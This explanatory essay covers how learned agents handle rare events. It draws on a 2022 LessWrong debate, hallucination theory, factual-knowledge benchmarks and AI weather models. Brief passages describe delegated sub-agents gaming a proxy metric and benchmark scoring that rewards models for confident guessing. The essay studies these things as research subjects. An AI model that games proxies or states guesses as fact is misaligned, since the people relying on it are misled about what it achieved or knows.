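# Rare Events and Learned Agents: Calibration, Wealth and Borrowed Experience

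## The argument over rare events and learned agents

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using patterns learned from data, rather than rules written by programmers. Such agents trade securities, steer cars and do office work. Their training data come mostly from ordinary conditions, in which crashes, wars and hundred-year floods almost never occur. An agent may therefore misestimate the likelihood of such events, and may respond poorly when one happens.

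A rare event is one that occurs too seldom in an agent's training data for the agent to learn its probability well from those data alone. Rarity therefore depends on the learner. Snow is a rare event for someone who learned to drive in Cairo but not for someone who learned in Oslo. The Cairo driver has a thin training distribution, which means training data with few or no examples from the region that matters, in this case icy roads.

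Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Tail calibration is calibration measured only on extreme outcomes, such as floods. A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail. If only two of her 1,000 forecasts concern floods, she can get both badly wrong and still have an excellent overall record.

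Some people expect rare events to severely impair learned agents, especially on long tasks. Others think the danger is overrated because such events seldom matter, wealth or power makes them survivable, and a model can read about more disasters than any person lives through. The two sides argued about this in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI safety.

### The scale problem and the horizon hypothesis

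A post called *The Scale Problem in AI* prompted the argument. It starts with a model-based agent, which predicts how the world will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Engineers usually cut the training data into episodes of some fixed length L and make many small corrections to the model so that it predicts the episodes better. If L is 15 seconds, the model may learn how objects push each other around but will probably not learn how people organize in long-term politics.

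L is a horizon, a length of time over which an agent is trained or must plan. A pupil who studies only for Friday's quiz has a horizon of a week, and a worker who saves for a pension has one of decades. A later comment in the thread points out that the training and planning horizons are mostly independent. An agent can plan a year ahead with a model trained only on quarter-hour periods, although the plan may be poor.

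The post describes three exceptions. An agent can piece together a train journey lasting hours because the journey consists of short events that its model already covers. Long-run behaviour is also easy to extrapolate from short observations when nothing important is hidden, though this is rarely true of people. GPT-3, the language model of the time, did rather well on long-term questions because it learned from human descriptions, whose writers had already picked out the factors that matter over years.

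One commenter went further and argued that short episodes contain a lot of information about long stretches of time. An agent that sees people walk into an office building has reason to infer that they have jobs, and that they work to support their families. The post's author asked how the agent would answer those "why" questions from 15 minutes of video. The author thought short episodes teach long-term behaviour only for factors that the agent can observe and that vary enough within the episode. The commenter granted that the agent might need to read stories and other human media, and at that point neither was sure they still disagreed.

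The post draws on an older idea, the horizon hypothesis, that training becomes more expensive and the resulting agent less capable as the horizon grows. Readers recognized it from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The report's "effective horizon length" is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has improved its performance. In the simplest version, doubling that length doubles the data needed for training. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes the effective horizon length as a multiplier that can greatly affect forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

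The first person to comment on the 2022 post had already attacked this hypothesis in a comment on *Proposal*, in which Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested measuring how reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) generalizes as problems grow more complex. The commenter began with the case for the hypothesis. In a longer task, an agent has more states to consider for the same reward, and it is harder to tell which action earned it. One mathematical bound on an agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the ideal strategy) grows with the length of the episode to the power 3/2, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by about 2.8. If capability fell in the same way, an AI that matched humans on tasks lasting minutes would fail at tasks lasting months, and good short-term performance would give people an early warning.

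The comment then argues that regret is the wrong quantity. Regret measures the distance from the ideal strategy but gives little information about whether that strategy does better or worse with more time. A longer task often gives an agent more room to recover. A grandmaster may lose a one-minute chess game to an opponent he would beat in a longer one, and an AI that runs a company can dismiss a bad hire and try again. Some of the difficulty may also come from exploration. Suppose that an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct steps in a row, with two choices at each step. About one random attempt in a million succeeds, but a single recording of an expert shows all the correct steps. The commenter also cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training horizon was about one minute, but it learned to spend effort on an item whose benefit came 20 or 30 minutes later.

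Later work has not settled the matter. *Horizon Generalization*, a curator's summary of a controlled study at Microsoft Research, reports that models which learned cleanly on short sequences broke down on long ones, although the reasoning at each step was identical. This is thin evidence because the summary is second-hand. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones under some assumptions. It is also unclear which horizon to count. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that a language model's first phase of training, in which it predicts one piece of text at a time, has a horizon of 1, while the later phase that uses human feedback arguably has a longer one.

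### The claims in order

In the 2022 thread, the first commenter repeated that time is a resource and called the horizon hypothesis a "thin reed". Another participant agreed with much of this but thought it left something out, which led to a discussion of rare events. The argument that followed consists of six claims.

1. Objection: longer plans meet more rare events, and larger ones. An AI that runs a company for years has a long window in which a recession may come, profits may move to another part of the supply chain, or the sub-agents to which it delegates may misbehave for a while before it notices. Its success depends on plans that survive surprises which nobody could list beforehand. Short episodes seldom fail for such reasons, so an agent trained on them gets little practice and might need extremely hard training to generalize.
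2. Reply: a rare event, by definition, probably will not happen. Anyone who counts on such events to disable AIs and spare humans will therefore usually be disappointed, unless somebody can produce the event on demand.
3. Reply: humans handle rare events badly too, so it is unclear that AIs would be any worse.
4. Reply: the easiest protection is "to become wealthy so quickly that it's irrelevant", and an agent may be trying to become wealthy anyway.
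5. Reply: a model can learn from records. A stock-market AI trained on centuries of data would remember Black Friday more vividly than any living trader could. (The name belongs to a gold panic of 1869, though the commenter may have had a later crash in mind.)
6. Rejoinder: some important decisions defeat even those who have studied everything. Military history is full of generals who knew the earlier wars, faced an opponent in a situation with too many dimensions, and got it wrong in a new way.

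The objector called the misbehaviour of sub-agents "Goodharting". Goodhart's law holds that optimizing a proxy, a measure that stands in for the true goal, makes it a worse guide to that goal. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will soon hang up on difficult customers. Because the manager sees excellent figures for months, the damage can grow large before anyone finds it.

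The reply about wealth uses the terms "ruin" and "empowerment". Ruin is a loss from which the agent cannot recover. For example, a gambler who loses all her money cannot place another bet, however good that bet would be. Empowerment means gaining resources or options that are useful for many different goals, such as savings or a driving licence. The commenter described rare events as a "convergent drive" for empowerment, meaning that they would give agents with quite different aims the same reason to seek money and power.

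The commenter supported the reply about records with an analogy. An image classifier trained on many labelled photographs recognizes dog breeds better than almost any human, even one whose visual skills are otherwise superior. Preparing for a crash may be more like knowing every kind of terrier than like recognizing a new kind after a few examples. If so, a large memory helps a great deal, but only if the next crash resembles earlier ones. The example of the generals is a reason to doubt that it will, at least when an opponent is looking for something the other side has never seen.

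The objector nevertheless conceded a good deal. After rereading the post, the objector found that it discussed a more advanced agent than they had in mind. Once an agent can turn historical accounts in internet text into probabilities, the length of its training episodes might no longer matter much. The objector also agreed that humans handle rare events poorly, since very few people have succeeded through several upheavals in their field, and expected a reasonably good general AI to do better. But the objector still thought that an AI that rapidly improves itself would meet more surprises than usual, because few past cases resemble the task of giving a more capable successor the right goals.

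The objector's clarification was more useful than the concessions. The objector wrote that "tail risk" could be read throughout as events with "too low a frequency in the training distribution" for the agent to be well calibrated. Rarity then depends on the training data rather than the world, which weakens the reply that rare events by definition do not happen. The Cairo driver who moves to Oslo, for example, meets snow every winter. An event can also be rare in the world but common in the data. A crash that happened once may be described in thousands of books, so it appears many times in a language model's training text.

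### The arithmetic of exposure

How much more often does a long plan meet a rare event? If an event has probability p in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of occurring at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the annual probability p is 1%, the chance of at least one event is 9.6% over 10 years and 39.5% over 50. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours, so an agent that trains on 15-minute episodes can expect to see the event in about one of every 3.5 million episodes. If the event is a recession, the agent would learn little even from that episode, which would end long before the first layoffs.

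A single occurrence is also far too few for calibration. An estimate of a small probability based on k occurrences has a typical relative error of about 1 divided by the square root of k. To estimate a 1% yearly chance to within a tenth of its value, an agent needs around 100 occurrences, which would take 10,000 years, or 350 million episodes.

Those numbers look less forbidding when many copies of an agent collect data at once, since 1,000 cars can gather 10,000 years of driving in a decade. This works for events that strike each car separately, such as a collision at a crossroads. Adding copies does not help with shocks that hit everyone together, such as a recession, because all the copies collect data over the same ten years, which may contain one recession or none.

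The objection concerned the size of events as well as their number, and how large the extremes get depends on the shape of the tail. A tail is light if the chance of extreme values falls at least exponentially, and heavy if it falls more slowly, for example as a power of the value. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail and some people own many thousand times the average. Suppose that a firm goes through 100 times as many losses as before. If the chance of a loss above a given size halves with every extra million dollars, the largest loss typically grows by between six and seven million dollars. If that chance is inversely proportional to the square of the size, the largest loss typically becomes ten times as large. An agent's short experience is therefore a bad guide to the worst event during a long plan when the tail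 is heavy.

The reply that rare events probably will not happen is right about one kind of event over a short period, but a company faces many kinds. By the same arithmetic, if there are 50 independent kinds, each with a 1% yearly chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 39.5% in a single year and 99.3% within ten.

The importance of these odds also depends on who is asking. Somebody who hopes that a particular event with a 1% annual chance will stop a dangerous AI within 50 years has a 60.5% chance of being disappointed, so the commenter's scepticism on this point was justified. The owner of an agent that such an event would ruin faces a 39.5% chance of it happening in that time, and the fact that it probably won't happen is no comfort to her. Nor does it help her much that a human manager might have failed too, because that affects who wins a competition between humans and AIs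 but doesn't reduce her loss.

An agent relying on wealth to survive a rare event must build that wealth before the event happens. If this takes ten years, an event with a 1% annual chance has a 9.6% chance of happening first, and borrowing to grow faster may increase the loss the event would cause. Two centuries of data contain on average only two such events, and there is a 13% chance that they contain none. Even with a perfect record of two crashes, a model can only roughly estimate how often to expect another. A better estimate requires evidence from other countries or markets, or an understanding of causes, and its accuracy depends on how well these apply to the case at hand.

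### How success falls with the length of a task

There are measurements of how AI agents fare on longer tasks, though they concern ordinary failures more than rare events. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports an agent's 50% time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs for it, that the agent completes half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for METR's data on software and reasoning tasks. The hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next moment if one has not failed yet, stays constant throughout. Success then decays as radioactive material does. With T for the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

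P(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

The exposure formula applies to an agent's own mistakes as it does to recessions. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks.

In 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts and which lets the hazard change over time:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ).

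When κ = 1, this is Ord's model, in which the hazard is constant. When κ is below 1, the hazard declines, so an agent becomes less likely to fail in each further hour the longer it has survived. Hamilton found κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. For a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate is 0.4% with a constant hazard, 5% with a κ of 0.7, and 22% with the human value.

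Both curves fit the available data about equally well but diverge where the data are scarcest. Ord has since written that Hamilton is "probably right" about the declining hazard. In Hamilton's analysis, larger models had longer horizons but no visibly better κ, although he warned that the estimates are noisy. METR, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was already "at least 16 hours". It is therefore unknown whether the strongest systems' chance of success on a month of work is small or negligible.

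Even a perfect curve would do little to answer the objection. Software tasks that take a few hours seldom expose an agent to anything like a recession or a hostile general. A declining hazard may also reflect the agent becoming familiar with the task as it works, but an agent's early success does not make a market crash less likely.

### What the cases can test

Each side is right about some events and some agents, so general argument can resolve little more. Three factual questions remain.

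The first is about calibration, specifically how well an agent can judge the probability of events that its training data barely contain, and whether good calibration on ordinary days carries over to the extremes. Evidence on this comes from language models, weather models, driverless cars and agents that optimize a faulty reward.

The second question is whether wealth or power protects an agent that has misjudged the odds. The answer should depend on how large the loss can become, whether it grows with the agent's wealth, and whether the money comes in time. An insurer, a buyer of solar panels and a hedge fund that grew rich before its crash differ in these respects.

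The third is whether knowledge learned from records can replace experience. Trading models learn from long price histories, and language models in war games are trained on accounts of more crises than any general has read about, so researchers can check how these models behave when the next crisis differs from those on record.

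## Facts that appear once in a language model's training text

The simplest case of thin data is a fact that nothing else in the data helps to predict, such as the birthday of a little-known person. It may appear only once in a language model's training text, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

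Such an answer is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Birthdays are seldom important, but they allow an exact mathematical analysis of a learner that has run out of data. The analysis starts with an estimate of how much is missing from the data.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of something new, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations that are of something seen exactly once. Suppose a learner reads 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, drawn independently from the same source, and 2,000 of them concern a person who appears nowhere else in the sample. The estimated probability that the next statement will concern somebody new is 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

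The share of statements about people mentioned only once in a sample estimates the probability that the next statement will be about somebody new. If we set aside one of 10,000 statements, its person is new relative to the other 9,999 exactly when the full sample mentions that person once. A person who accounts for a share p of all statements is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − p)^n. The expected probability of meeting somebody new is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all people, while the expected share of single mentions is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). These differ by at most 1/n. For 10,000 statements, a bound that Kalai and colleagues use puts the true probability within about six percentage points of the estimate, with 99% confidence.

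The estimate covers the unseen people as a group and gives no information about any one of them. A count of k occurrences leaves a relative error of about 1/√k, so the frequency of a person seen once is uncertain by about 100%. A learner can therefore estimate fairly well how often it will encounter someone new, but it can predict almost nothing about who that will be.

More training text does not necessarily reduce the share of facts that appear only once. When the frequencies of facts follow a power law, that share often stays constant as the text grows, because new text introduces new obscure people as well as mentioning the old ones again.

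### Why a calibrated model makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the Good–Turing estimate to prove a lower bound on hallucination. Its assumptions make learning easy in most respects. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model generates text without a misleading prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. The proof also assumes that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text.

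Calibration needs a definition that suits a program which produces text. Group statements by the probability with which the model produces them. The model is calibrated if each group takes up the same share of its output as of real text. Then, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300r − 6.2/√n.

Here m is the share of training facts seen exactly once, c is the model's miscalibration, r is the ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of documents. Suppose 20% of training facts appear exactly once, there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The model then hallucinates in at least 14% of its statements if it was trained on 10,000 documents, and in at least 19.9% if it was trained on 100 million.

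A model that only repeats facts from its training text illustrates the idea of the proof. It never errs, but it is miscalibrated by about 20%, because it assigns all its probability to facts that make up only about 80% of future text. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that 20% to statements absent from its training text. Nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false, because it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. The technical part of the proof shows that grouping the statements cannot shift much of the probability of unseen statements onto seen facts. The factor of 300 comes from turning a result about the average into one that holds for 99% of training sets.

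Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than m, so nobody can improve the bound much. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the theorem. Once the missing probability exceeds the error term, a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and it then does so at a rate roughly equal to the missing probability.

Birthdays themselves escape this version. Each person has only 364 false dates for one true one, so 300r is 0.82 and the bound is empty. Kalai and colleagues closed the gap in 2025 with a theorem that also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". They assume that each question has one right answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and that the training text gives either this answer in a fixed wording or "I don't know". The singleton rate s is the number of questions answered exactly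 once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration at a single cut-off. The third term shrinks slowly. For 10,000 examples it is 0.90, so the theorem gives no information at all. For a singleton rate of 20% and a calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

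The proof uses the language model as a classifier that tells right answers from wrong ones. The classifier's test is half valid answers and half random errors, and it accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/K. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, less the miscalibration. If the training data never answer a question, the trained model cannot depend on the right answer, so we can treat that answer as drawn after training. On such questions the classifier is wrong half the time on average, whatever rule the model has learned. Because the bound doubles the classifier's error rate, the model's error rate is at least about the probability of meeting an unanswered question, which the singleton rate estimates.

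A well-trained model can be expected to be calibrated because training corrects errors that are simple to fix. If the answers above the cut-off have too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities by a single factor lowers the training loss. OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after its first phase of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

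*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, reports a controlled test with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. The theorem permits a slope of one half rather than one because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the text, which made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. Reducing hallucination can therefore worsen calibration, at least when a model has to answer.

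### How lightly training weighs a rare event

The theorems concern events that are missing from the data. Training also does little to make a model's probability for a rare event accurate when the event is present. The first phase of a language model's training minimizes log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

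Let an event have a true probability of 0.1%, and let a model give it 0.01%. The expected extra log loss per case is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats.

This tenfold error adds (0.001 − 0.0001)², or 0.00000081, to the expected Brier score. It adds about as much to the expected log loss as forecasting a 47.4% chance of heads for a fair coin, but the coin error adds over 800 times more to the expected Brier score.

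Predicting 1% for the same event, ten times its true probability, adds about 0.0067 nats to the expected log loss, nearly five times as much as understating the probability tenfold. A model unsure of the order of magnitude therefore loses less by erring low, although underestimating is usually more dangerous for an agent facing ruin.

Over 10,000 independent cases of the same kind, the understatement adds 14 nats of loss in total, which is overwhelming evidence against it. But thin data contain fewer cases than that. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs, and then models that give it a lower probability score better on the training data.

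An example from Kalai and Vempala also shows that models with similar log loss can hallucinate at very different rates. If a change makes a model print only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise leaves its behavior unchanged, the model hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs. Its log loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per document, which is small compared with the unpredictability of a long document.

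### Abstaining and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first phase of training. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a question-answer database with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything it can't answer. A later phase of training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

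They blame the slow progress on how models are tested. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a blank earns nothing, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering with confidence c is then c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points by their formula, though the paper prints 2.

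This kind of training works to some extent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that taught a language model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. The developers had to build the examples from the model's own attempts, because models differ in what they know. This training was only about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture.

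Abstaining can reduce hallucinations, but it leaves questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all the questions, which is little help to a user who needs an answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also found that abstention performed poorly on tasks with long answers, such as biographies, which contain dozens of claims. A model may know most of those claims, so it does better if it leaves out only the doubtful ones.

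A model that can look a fact up does not have to choose between guessing and declining to answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models to suppress what they remembered and rely on the evidence supplied to them. When these models could also decline to answer, the share of their attempted answers that were correct was on average 17.4 percentage points higher than for ordinary models, and they answered no fewer questions correctly. Calibration improved most where the evidence was incomplete or misleading. However, search cannot find the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Kalai and colleagues also note that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails.

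### Rarity with and without a pattern

These theorems cover only facts without a pattern, which is the best reason not to extend them to recessions or storms. Probably nobody has ever written down most true statements such as "572 is less than 120,523", yet a model that has learned how numbers work can get all of them right. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on such systematic facts. There is also no statistical reason for them to hallucinate on facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published books, so invented book titles need another explanation, perhaps a model's limited capacity.

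Better reasoning can fix an error when the answer follows from a rule. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. R1 could not work out Kalai's birthday this way, because a birthday doesn't follow from a rule.

Some facts fall between these extremes because a model has stored them but does not always produce them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes failure to store a fact from failure to recall it by testing the same fact twice, once with its full source text as context, which measures whether the model has stored it, and once with barely enough context to make the question clear. The paper concludes that recall is the bottleneck. If so, some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge can be repaired without new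 data.

Most rare events that matter to an agent are partly arbitrary and partly predictable from more common events. Snow is new to the Cairo driver, but she has already learned something about braking distances from wet roads. A recession brings late payments and falling orders, which a firm also sees in ordinary bad months, though the date it starts may be close to arbitrary. In Kalai and Vempala's lunch example, people who eat the same meal in the same place every day break the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely, so a model that learns their habits can hallucinate less than the bound for arbitrary facts would suggest.

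A language model can easily reproduce the date of a crash that its training text describes many times, but that crash is still only one observation of how often crashes occur. This limitation matters for any trading model that draws on a long market history.

### How much current models know about obscure facts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested both what models know and whether they decline to answer when unsure. In *AA-Omniscience*, they gave 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, without search or other tools, and told them to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth in November 2025.

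GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and it was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about half of the questions, despite the instruction. Claude 4.1 Opus guessed less and so came first, with a score of only 4.8. In September of that year, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 score of only 55.6 out of 100 on 1,000 short factual questions.

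Models have since improved a great deal. In two later sets of results from Artificial Analysis, the best AA-Omniscience score had risen to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) in one and 44 (GPT-6 Astra) in the other. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the rest. The highest accuracy is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The 2025 results are therefore out of date as evidence that language models cannot recognize their own ignorance.

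A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier questions, 1%, presumably because it declined almost all of them. The benchmark also provides limited evidence about rarity, because its makers selected questions for difficulty and did not count how often each fact occurs in training text.

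*I-CALM* (2026) addresses rarity more directly by comparing GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on common and rare facts, using popularity as the measure, under several schemes that rewarded answering and abstaining differently. Under every scheme, both models were better calibrated on common facts, as measured by the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Under the baseline scheme, each model was wrong on about 65% of the rare-fact questions it answered. The study's method, which encourages a model to abstain when its confidence is low, reduced this error rate for GPT-5 mini by 12 points, to about 53%. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current models may do much better.

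### When the agent has to act

A model can be calibrated even when it has little data, and the theorems do not show otherwise. For example, a model that gives each day of the year a 1/365 chance of being Kalai's birthday is perfectly calibrated. Its ignorance does no harm until it picks one date and states it as fact. An agent can avoid this error by keeping the full probability distribution and choosing an action that works reasonably well across the possibilities.

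Abstaining is the best remedy when a model is answering questions, but an agent often can't abstain. A driver on an icy bend can brake, steer or do nothing, and each choice has consequences. Sometimes she can slow down early or hand over to somebody else, and an agent that recognizes unfamiliar conditions in time has similar options. After that point it needs a usable probability, and small errors in log loss can be expensive. Suppose a firm can pay $2,000 a year to insure against a $5 million loss that has a true annual chance of 0.1%. The cover is worth $5,000 a year on average, but an agent that puts the chance at 0.01% values it at $500 and turns it down. That error added only 0.0014 nats to the average log loss in training, but it costs the firm $3,000 a year on average and leaves it open to ruin.

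The Good–Turing estimate offers some protection. If 20% of an agent's observations are of things it has seen only once, it can expect about a fifth of what comes next to be new, and can keep spare cash or time without knowing what it will need them for. But the estimate doesn't measure how much damage the new events will do. It also assumes that the future comes from the same source as the past, which a changing market or a clever opponent can make false. For rare events that follow a pattern, such as a storm somewhat stronger than any on record, the theorems set no lower bound on error, and only checking tail calibration against real extremes can show how far the pattern holds.

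## Weather models and storms stronger than any in the training data

Strong and weak storms obey the same physical laws, so a model might learn from weaker storms how one stronger than any on record would behave. Weather is also a convenient test of learned models because forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right.

Meteorologists have long relied on numerical models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of physics step by step. A leading one is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An AI weather model instead learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, and repeats that step to forecast days ahead. It runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a numerical model and is often more accurate on average. Most such models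 learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that they therefore still depend on physics-based models for their training data and, in general, for the starting conditions of each forecast.

The training data for AI weather models usually begin in 1979, so they contain few or no examples of the strongest storms possible in a given place. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. For these models, a gray swan is an event stronger than any in their training data.

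### Removing the strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 with the strong tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) removed. This made those storms gray swans for the model, stronger than any in its training data. Cyclones with lower air pressure at their centre are stronger, so they deleted every moment at which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including almost all storms in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step scale of hurricane strength.

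The team made a control version by removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms. Two more versions left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The team trained five models on each of these datasets and five on the full data, then tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

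Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023, was one of the 20. In almost all forecasts from the full-data and control models, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

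The other storms gave similar results. If a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the models trained without strong storms forecast that it would strengthen for about a day and then nearly stop, close to the limit of their training data. If the cyclone was already beyond that limit at the start, they forecast that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. The control models did about as well as the full-data ones, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure.

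Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. They failed only on the intensity of those storms, and nothing in their forecasts signalled an error. The experiment reproduces, under controlled conditions, the case of the forecaster in the first section, whose overall record was excellent but whose flood forecasts were wrong.

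The models trained without strong storms from a single basin did much better in that basin. They forecast that every tested cyclone would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa. In 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the full-data models. They had evidently learned something about typhoons from strong Atlantic storms, even though their inputs implicitly reveal the location.

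Whether training on one kind of storm helps a model forecast another seems to depend on what drives the storms rather than on a single number such as pressure. All the training sets contained storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the models forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive the storms outside the tropics, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

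Researchers often propose adding physical constraints to AI models as a remedy, so Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance of forces that links wind to pressure around a cyclone. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full-data models and those trained without strong storms violated it. The full-data models still forecast the storms fairly well, so violating this balance cannot by itself explain why the others failed.

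The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme. The researchers expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in similar ways, but retraining those models to find out would be expensive.

### Carrying a storm over from another region

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing about $3 billion in insured losses. An average of 60 mm of rain fell within 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city. The most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that Dubai gets a day this wet about once in 150 years. Even so, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast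 stayed below 33 mm.

The study distinguishes two ways a model could succeed at this. Extrapolation means forecasting an intensity beyond the local maximum by learning from weaker events nearby. Translocation means learning from events in other regions that are at least as strong and work in the same way. For example, a model trained on traffic in both Cairo and Oslo might handle snow in Cairo by translocation, because its training data include Oslo's winters.

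Translocation can work only for a regional gray swan, an event that is new to its region although equally strong events of the same kind have occurred elsewhere in the training data. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event in the data. Removing one basin's strong cyclones from the training data created regional gray swans, and removing those of every basin created global ones.

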